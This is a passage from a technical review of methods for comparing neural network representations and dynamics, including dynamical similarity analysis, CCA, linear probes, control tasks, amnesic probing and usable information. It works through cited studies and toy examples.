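Ostrow and colleagues recommend choosing both by how well the fitted matrix predicts the data. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) lists the need to tune the delay as a practical difficulty. Some evidence suggests that DSA tolerates different settings. When Ostrow and colleagues used DSA to identify which learning rule had trained a network, accuracy was 88.5% with their main settings and averaged 81% over a wide range of settings.

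*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of rank. They warn that too high a rank adds spurious patterns to the comparison and too low a rank loses real ones. Their method estimates each system's rank by counting the singular values that exceed what noise alone would produce, then uses the larger of the two ranks for both systems. In a test on a three-variable chaotic system projected onto 128 noisy channels, it recovered the correct rank of 3 at moderate noise levels.

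They also speed up the search for $C$. The original method took at least 30 seconds per comparison on a graphics processor, so comparing all pairs of 2,880 networks one at a time would take almost four years.

### Does a small distance mean the same computation?

Ostrow and colleagues base DSA on *topological conjugacy*. Two systems with update rules $f$ and $g$ are conjugate if some one-to-one relabelling $\varphi$ of their states, continuous in both directions, satisfies

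$$\varphi(f(x)) = g(\varphi(x))$$

Two networks are conjugate if the states of one can be relabelled one-to-one as the states of the other, so that taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step. Networks A and B in the table are not conjugate, because B has a state that leads to itself and A does not.

In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue that DSA is not a valid test of conjugacy, because it can miss systems that are conjugate and match systems that are not. To see how it can miss a match, suppose one unit halves its state at every step and another always holds the cube of that state, so the second unit's state is divided by eight at every step. The units are conjugate because cubing is a valid relabelling. But the fitted matrices are the single numbers 0.5 and 0.125, which no rotation can change, so the DSA distance is 0.375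 instead of zero.

CCA also doesn't find a perfect match here. If the first unit's values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the correlation between those values and their cubes is 0.92.

DSA can also match systems that are not conjugate. In one of Godara and colleagues' examples, each system's state is an endless sequence of random symbols that shifts by one place per step. One system uses two symbols and the other uses three. Their exact Koopman operators are the same up to a generalised rotation, so even a perfect version of DSA could not distinguish them. But the two-symbol system has $2^n$ sequences that repeat every $n$ steps, while the three-symbol system has $3^n$, so no relabelling can match the systems.

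Their numerical tests confirm that DSA can assign a large distance to systems that match. They took simple contracting systems, relabelled the states smoothly and applied DSA with 100 delays. The relabelled systems were conjugate to the originals, but the distance, after scaling for rank, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8. Their own method considers only alignments that come from a relabelling of states, and its distance never exceeded about 0.08. However, they gave it a family of relabellings that included the correct one, and a researcher comparing two trained networks would not have such a family.

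Conjugacy is not always the right standard, either. It treats halving a state and dividing it by eight as equivalent, but a network that must forget an event after a fixed time needs one particular rate, so a method that distinguishes the two rates is more useful there. Godara and colleagues themselves accept that weaker kinds of similarity can be meaningful, as long as nobody mistakes them for conjugacy.

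Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino point out that conjugacy also ignores geometry. Their measure compares how two networks stretch small changes in the input. If the networks stretch every direction equally except one, which one network stretches three times as much as the other, the distance is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. CCA would ignore a uniform stretch of this kind. Using their measure, they report differences between recurrent networks and state-space models, the family that includes Mamba, on a working-memory task.

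### Separating a network's rule from its input

DSA fits a single matrix to the recorded states, so that matrix can reflect regularities in the input rather than the network's own dynamics. In the earlier example, a unit copies an AR(1) input with a coefficient of 0.95. The unit has no memory, but its fitted transition is 0.95, the same as for a unit that retains 95% of its state at each step and receives white noise.

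Huang and Rajan (2026) describe a remedy, *InputDSA*, which fits separate terms for the state and the input. In its basic form, the model is

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B s$$

where $s$ is the input that drives the step. For the copying unit, this gives $A = 0$ and $B = 1$. For the unit with memory, it gives $A = 0.95$.

*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA (2026)* applies InputDSA to 100 recurrent networks with fixed internal weights in three reinforcement learning environments. The input combines the current observation with the agent's previous action and reward. InputDSA gives one distance for the internal dynamics and another for how input enters the network.

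The paper describes the model as predicting the next state from the current state and the current input $s$, but the current state already includes that input. If the code does the same, the fit omits the new input that drives each step. For the copying unit, the state and the input would then be identical, and the fit could not distinguish $A = 0.95$ from $B = 0.95$. Using the next step's input as $s$ would avoid this.

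Comparisons of dynamics also need untrained baselines, because a close match between two trained networks may have little to do with their training. The Mamba networks in *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* illustrate this.

### Choosing a comparison

CCA can test what a network's state contains, such as whether an agent's state linearly encodes its path, whether two layers hold the same information in different coordinates, or how much of an earlier state remains in a later one. Pairing each state with the state one step later makes the order of steps matter, but the correlations measure only how predictable the next state is, so they can't distinguish a network that rotates its state by 30° at each step from one that rotates it by 90°.

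Questions about how a network's state changes over time require a comparison of dynamics, such as whether two networks store a memory at separate stable points or along a line, or whether an agent's state would settle into a cycle without a repeating input. When the weights are available, fixed points and their Jacobians seem the better choice because they come from the network's actual update rule. DSA is more useful for recordings, or for large collections of networks where a fixed-point search is impractical. If the systems receive structured input, the model DSA fits should include it.

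Some claims require comparing both states and dynamics. To argue that a trained network works like motor cortex, a researcher would want to show that its states encode the same movements and change over time in the same way. If the canonical correlations are high but the fitted dynamics are very different, the two systems may both be tracking the same movement, as in the systems with matching averages. If the dynamics are similar but the canonical correlations are low, the systems may follow the same rule in coordinates that no linear map relates, or they may apply the same kind of rule to different content, such as two integrators that add up different inputs.

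## What can a linear readout miss, and what can it wrongly suggest?

Two matrices can be related even if their canonical correlations are all zero. For example, if a unit's activation $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, it is uncorrelated with the target $y = x^2$. This result depends on both how the network represents $x$ and which values are recorded. If the network instead has two units, $\max(x, 0)$ and $\max(-x, 0)$, their sum is $|x|$, and linear regression on them predicts $y$ with an R² of 0.94. The original single unit also gives an R² of 0.94 if the recording contains only positive values of $x$.

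### Curved representations

Angles cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent's heading $\theta$ is spread evenly around the circle and two of its units hold $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Linear regression on these units explains only 61% of the variance of the heading in degrees, because the value in degrees jumps from 180 to −180 at a point where the state hardly changes. If E contains $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ instead of that value, the R² is 1.

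Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish two ways of counting dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to specify a point on a curve or surface. The embedding dimension is the number of linear dimensions the curve or surface spans. A flat ring has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an embedding dimension of 2, but a twisted ring can span many more linear dimensions. The paper describes recordings by Chaudhuri and colleagues in which the activity of head-direction cells in mice formed a twisted ring.

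CCA counts embedding dimensions, which can outnumber the variables they encode. If two networks both linearly encode $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$, $\cos 2\theta$, $\sin 2\theta$, $\cos 3\theta$ and $\sin 3\theta$, they have six canonical correlations of 1 but share only one variable, $\theta$. The ten or more high correlations in the maze agents therefore need not correspond to as many separate facts about the path.

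### A sequence stored by magnitude

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. Its weak version applies to some concepts and its strong version to all of them. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) presents a counterexample to the strong version in small GRUs.

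GRUs were trained to read one to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. During repetition, the network receives each token it produces as its next input. The hidden state at the end of reading has to hold the whole sequence.

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position has its own linear subspace of the state. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced one position's dimensions with those from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated the original sequence with that position's token changed to match. When this failed for most network sizes, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

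Their third guess came from the smallest networks' update gates, which closed gradually and all together as the sequence went on. This suggested that the network stores every token in the same dimensions but makes later tokens smaller. To test it, they swapped a token at position $j$ by adding a scaled difference of two learned vectors:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + s_j \odot (\hat x - x)$$

Here $x$ represents the old token and $\hat x$ the new one, $s_j$ contains one scale per unit, which depends only on the position, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication.

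| Units | Task accuracy | Swap in single-token subspaces | Swap in token-pair subspaces | Swap by magnitude | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

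In the 64-unit network, both linear swaps failed, while the magnitude swap worked 87% of the time. Fixing the scaling parameters, so that the scale no longer shrank exponentially with position, cut the magnitude swap's success rate to 21%.

#### Why a linear probe fails here

Csordás and colleagues also built a toy network that stores tokens by magnitude and nothing else. If $x_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th token, its state after reading is, apart from a constant,

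$$h = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 + 0.16\,x_3 + \dots$$

The first token contributes more to the state than all the later ones combined, so the output layer can identify it. The network then subtracts that token's contribution, which leaves the second token's as the largest, and so on. This is called an onion representation because the network has to peel off one token to reach the next.

We can work out what CCA would find in this toy network. Suppose every sequence has nine tokens, drawn independently with equal probability, and the 30 embeddings are linearly independent. Let E contain 30 yes/no columns for each position. The state spans 29 dimensions after centring, and it is a weighted sum of E's columns, so all 29 canonical correlations are 1. But each variate mixes all nine positions. The R² for the $j$-th token is

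$$R_j^2 = 0.84 \times 0.16^{\,j-1}$$

which gives 0.84, 0.13 and 0.02 for the first three. CCA finds a perfect relation, linear regression can barely detect the third token, and the network still repeats the whole sequence correctly.

More powerful probes don't necessarily help. For the 64-unit GRU, a linear probe scored 0.01, a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.04, and a probe that removed one token at a time scored 0.97. These scores appear to be the fraction of whole sequences decoded correctly, since guessing single tokens would already give 0.03. The linear probe may therefore have decoded the earliest tokens well despite its low score.

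Small size can be only part of the explanation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks lack room for a separate direction for every combination of token and position, but a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences from 64-unit GRUs that they trained without feeding outputs back during repetition. This feedback seems to matter as much as size, because peeling depends on it.

R² can also understate how well a linear classifier recovers tokens, as in the 64-unit GRU without feedback. With nine tokens, the yes/no columns span 9 × 29 = 261 directions of equal variance, so 64 units can give a pooled R² of at most 64/261, or about 0.25. A classifier can still do well, because it is correct whenever the right token scores higher than the other 29.

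#### How far the counterexample reaches

The result is consistent with the weak version of the hypothesis, which the larger GRUs support. Other challenges concern whether features are one-dimensional. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues showing that some features of language models need more than one dimension. Olah (2024) responded that the important claim is that features are directions, not that each has only one dimension. An onion representation contradicts that claim more directly, because a token's representation has the same direction at every position and the positions differ only in its magnitude.

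Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs on one simple task, and they note that onion representations suit reading items in a fixed order but not looking up an arbitrary item. It is an open question whether larger recurrent networks trained on text store anything this way.

A linear probe recovered 89% of the 256-unit GRU's sequences, but swapping single-token subspaces worked only 18% of the time. The successful swaps suggest that the network stores pairs, but someone who had run only the probe might have concluded that it keeps a separate slot for each token.

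### Would the readout also work for random labels?

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may succeed because of what it learns about the labels rather than how the network represents them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on a control task. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, the control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag and uses it for every occurrence of that word, so a probe can learn the task only by memorising words.

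They applied it to ELMo, a language model made of two layers of bidirectional LSTMs, and to an untrained bidirectional LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input:

| Representation | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
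| Untrained LSTM | One hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | One hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its accuracy on layer 1 by only 0.1 points for the real tags but by 21.6 points for random tags. Linear probes are clearly less prone to memorising, though the linear probe's 71% accuracy on random tags still reflects a lot of it. Restricting that probe's weights to rank 10 reduced its accuracy on random tags to 64.0%, while accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.2 points. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, did not reliably help the probes with hidden layers.

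On accuracy alone, layer 2 is barely better than the untrained LSTM. Hewitt and Liang argue that layer 2's higher selectivity shows a real difference, because a probe on layer 2 can rely less on recognising individual words. This is plausible, but selectivity also rises when a layer loses information about word identity, so higher selectivity alone doesn't show that the layer has gained information about grammar.

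Shuffling the embedding table, one of the controls that separate training from memory, applies the same idea to CCA.

The number of dimensions a probe needs can also distinguish real tags from random ones. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) projected ELMo's 1,024-dimensional states onto smaller and smaller subspaces and trained a probe on each. In layer 2, the probe needed only 6 dimensions to come within 5 percentage points of its best accuracy on parts of speech, compared with 256 for random tags. The probe had a hidden layer, and linear probes did slightly worse, so the information occupies few dimensions but not all of it can be read linearly.

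### Properties the task never needed

A property can be decodable from a trained network without serving the task the network was trained on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, yet a probe could still tell past from present in new sentences.

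For a bidirectional LSTM that averages its hidden states, the probe identified tense correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Ravichander and colleagues used a probe with 200 hidden units, so these results show that tense was decodable but not whether it was linearly decodable.

Most of the information about tense came from the word embeddings, which were pretrained on other text. With randomly initialized embeddings, accuracy fell to 63.1% after past-tense training and 63.8% after ordinary training. Testing an untrained encoder with the same random embeddings would show whether learning the task contributed any of the remaining accuracy.

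In a cleaner test, the networks reported whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter *c* into a random half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance. Across LSTMs of 10 to 600 units, the smaller networks encoded less about the *c* but did the task equally well. Wider hidden states can therefore hold more irrelevant content, which is one more reason to expect a long canonical spectrum from a wide network.

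### Removing a decodable property

If a network uses a property, removing it should hurt performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a Transformer trained to fill in missing words. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representation.
2. Project the representation onto the directions that the classifier ignores.
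3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered representation to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

Removing many directions does damage regardless of what they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

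| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
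| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe easily finds the starts and ends of phrases, but removing this information doesn't hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. Coarse parts of speech are the most convincing case of information that the model uses, because removing 264 random directions lowers word-prediction accuracy by about 4 points, while targeted removal lowers it by 32. For grammatical relations, the method leaves only 30 dimensions, and random removal hurts prediction almost as much as targeted removal.

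In these tests, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. Whether the model uses a property can therefore depend on what it is doing at the time.

#### A gentler removal with CCA

CCA can remove a property by removing far fewer directions. Let E hold the yes/no columns for the property. For every pair of variates with a correlation above zero, we set the variate of H to its mean by moving the state along the variate's pattern, using the same formula as for the maze agents. This removes all the covariance between H and E, because the patterns rebuild it exactly. No linear regression on the new states can then predict the property, at least on the rows used for fitting. With 12 classes, E's columns span only 11 dimensions, so removing 11 directions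 is enough, whereas Elazar and colleagues removed 264. They projected out each classifier's weights, which left other units that correlate with the property, and the next classifier used those.

Both methods remove only linear information. If the property is also present in a nonlinear form, a later nonlinear step could still use it, so an unchanged result doesn't prove that the network ignores the property. In a recurrent network, the next input may restore the property, so the removal has to be repeated at every step, with weights fitted to states that the altered network reaches.

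Removing a decodable subspace sometimes confirms that it matters. Hernandez and Andreas selectively impaired BERT's ability to make verbs agree with nouns by applying linear transformations to its last layer. The hidden-state interventions in maze agents likewise test whether CCA variates matter.

### Named variables and variates nobody named

A probe tests for one variable that the researcher chose, whereas CCA finds its targets among the weighted sums of E's columns. CCA can therefore reveal shared structure that nobody had thought to name, but the variates may not match any concept.

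Suppose an agent's hidden state has one unit for distance to the goal, $d$, and one for time since the start, $t$. Both units have noise $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ of variance 1, independent of each other and of everything else:

$$H = (d + \varepsilon_1,\; t + \varepsilon_2), \qquad E = (d,\; t)$$

Let $d$ and $t$ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 in the recorded episodes. The variates of E are then proportional to $d + t$ and $d - t$, with squared correlations of 0.60 and 0.33. Neither variate is a natural quantity, even though the network keeps distance and time in separate units. The variates depend on how distance and time are correlated in these episodes, so different mazes could change them. A probe for distance gives an R² of 0.53, which is the average of the two squared correlations weighted by the share of the variance of $d$ along each variate, three quarters for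 the first and one quarter for the second.

Probes can miss variables that the researcher doesn't think to test. If the researcher probes a network's hidden state only for distance, the results won't show that the state also tracks time. CCA between the hidden states of two trained networks could show this, because time would appear as an extra correlation.

Probing and CCA work well in sequence. We can probe for every variable we can name, regress those variables out of both matrices, and apply CCA to what is left. If the held-out correlation stays well above the null and untrained baselines, this suggests that the representations share content we haven't named. Looking at the time steps where the canonical variate is highest and lowest may help us guess what that content is, and we can then test the guess with a probe on fresh data.

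### Total information and usable information

All these results depend on the choice of reader: a linear regression, a network with a hidden layer, or a procedure that peels off tokens. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rest their case for using the most powerful probe on an inequality. A probe that predicts a property $T$ from a representation $R$ gives a lower bound on their mutual information:

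$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - \text{(the probe's average loss)}$$

where $H(T)$ is the entropy of the property and the loss is the cross-entropy, the average of minus the log probability that the probe gives to the right answer. A better probe gives a tighter bound, however complex it is.

They also question whether total information is worth measuring. Processing a sentence never adds information, and a network that gives every sentence a different representation loses none, whether or not it has been trained. A perfect probe would therefore measure the same amount of information in every such network, and that amount would depend only on the language.

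Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's representation contains at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's, but the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages, with the largest gap, 0.13 bits, in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. They conclude that research should turn to how easily a probe can extract the information, and they mention one possible existing attempt to define this.

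*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses encrypted messages to illustrate how information can be present but unusable. An intercepted message contains full information about the sender's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decrypting the message makes it usable, even though this adds no information in the usual sense.

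Their definition starts from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to use. The usable information from H to E is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to E) = \text{(lowest loss in } \mathcal{V} \text{ without } H) - \text{(lowest loss in } \mathcal{V} \text{ with } H)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller set, processing can increase usable information, so training can create it even though training can't create information. Usable information also depends on which representation is used to predict the other, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) stresses when using it to compare representations.

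#### What CCA measures in these terms

Xu and colleagues show that linear regression is a special case. Suppose the reader predicts each row of E with a linear map plus a constant and assumes Gaussian noise with a fixed variance of ½ in every direction. The loss is then the squared error plus a constant, and the usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to E) = R^2 \cdot \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{EE}$$

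If we whiten E first, this becomes $\sum_i\rho_i^2$, so the sum of the squared canonical correlations is the information about whitened E that a linear reader can use. For the two-signal example, it is 0.64 + 0.5 = 1.14.

If the reader may also fit the covariance of the noise, the result is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to E) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log(1-\rho_i^2)$$

This formula, which gives 0.857 nats in the example, equals the mutual information when the data are Gaussian. When they are not, it can be a badly wrong estimate of mutual information, but it still measures exactly what this particular reader gains from H.

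Usable information doesn't measure how hard it is to find a good predictor. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) accounts for this difficulty by measuring how few bits one person needs to send the labels to another when both have the representations. The message length reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. According to Hernandez and Andreas, parts of speech and grammatical relations gave shorter messages than random control labels.

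Under these definitions, whether a linear probe is suitable depends on which part of the system uses the representation. In a recurrent network, one such part is the output layer, which usually applies a linear map before selecting an output. But the network can also process its state over several steps, as the 64-unit GRU does when it removes tokens one by one, and a linear probe may then be too weak to recover the information the network uses. Jazayeri and Ostojic similarly argue that linear readouts are a reasonable assumption for brain areas close to the senses and muscles, but that there is no prior reason to think the areas in between rely on the decoder an experimenter chooses.

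### A target fixed in advance by theory

Linear regression is most convincing when theory specifies the target before anyone looks at the hidden states. Belief states are a good example. Suppose a hidden process is in state A or B and switches with probability 0.1 after each step. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. An ideal observer sees only the outputs and keeps track of $b$, the probability that the process will be in state A at the next step. After a 1, the new value is

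$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.1 + 0.8 \times \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)}$$

A belief that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.74, 0.84 and then 0.55 after the outputs 1, 1, 0. If the same outputs come in the order 0, 1, 1, it ends at 0.77, because recent outputs affect it more.

The probability that the next output is a 1 is $0.2 + 0.6b$, a linear function of the belief $b$. Probabilities of longer continuations are also linear in $b$. A network that predicts perfectly must distinguish any two histories that lead to different beliefs, so we have reason to expect its state to encode $b$, though not necessarily linearly. The output layer usually works with the logarithms of probabilities. These are almost linear in $b$ here because the probabilities stay between 0.28 and 0.72, but they may not be in other processes.

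In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a process with three hidden states, for which the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. They trained a Transformer only to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map from its activations to the beliefs, and the map reproduced the fractal. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) report that recurrent networks also represent beliefs about the process that generates their data.

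A comparison with an untrained network is still necessary. In the two-state process, a decaying sum of recent outputs follows $b$ closely, so a recurrent network with random weights would probably also give a high R². Fine detail in a complicated pattern of beliefs is harder to explain by memory alone. Showing that the network uses the belief would require changing the belief's representation and checking that the network's predictions change in the way the theory implies.

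A low R² can result from the choice of target. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* reports LSTM and Mamba results for the ideal observer's uncertainty, which is a nonlinear function of the belief. In the two-state process, uncertainty is highest at $b = 0.5$ and falls equally on both sides, so its correlation with $b$ is exactly zero. A network could encode the belief with an R² of 1 and still give an R² of 0 for uncertainty. The low values for the LSTM and for Mamba's early layers therefore don't show that those states lack the belief. Regressing the belief vector on the hidden states would test this directly.
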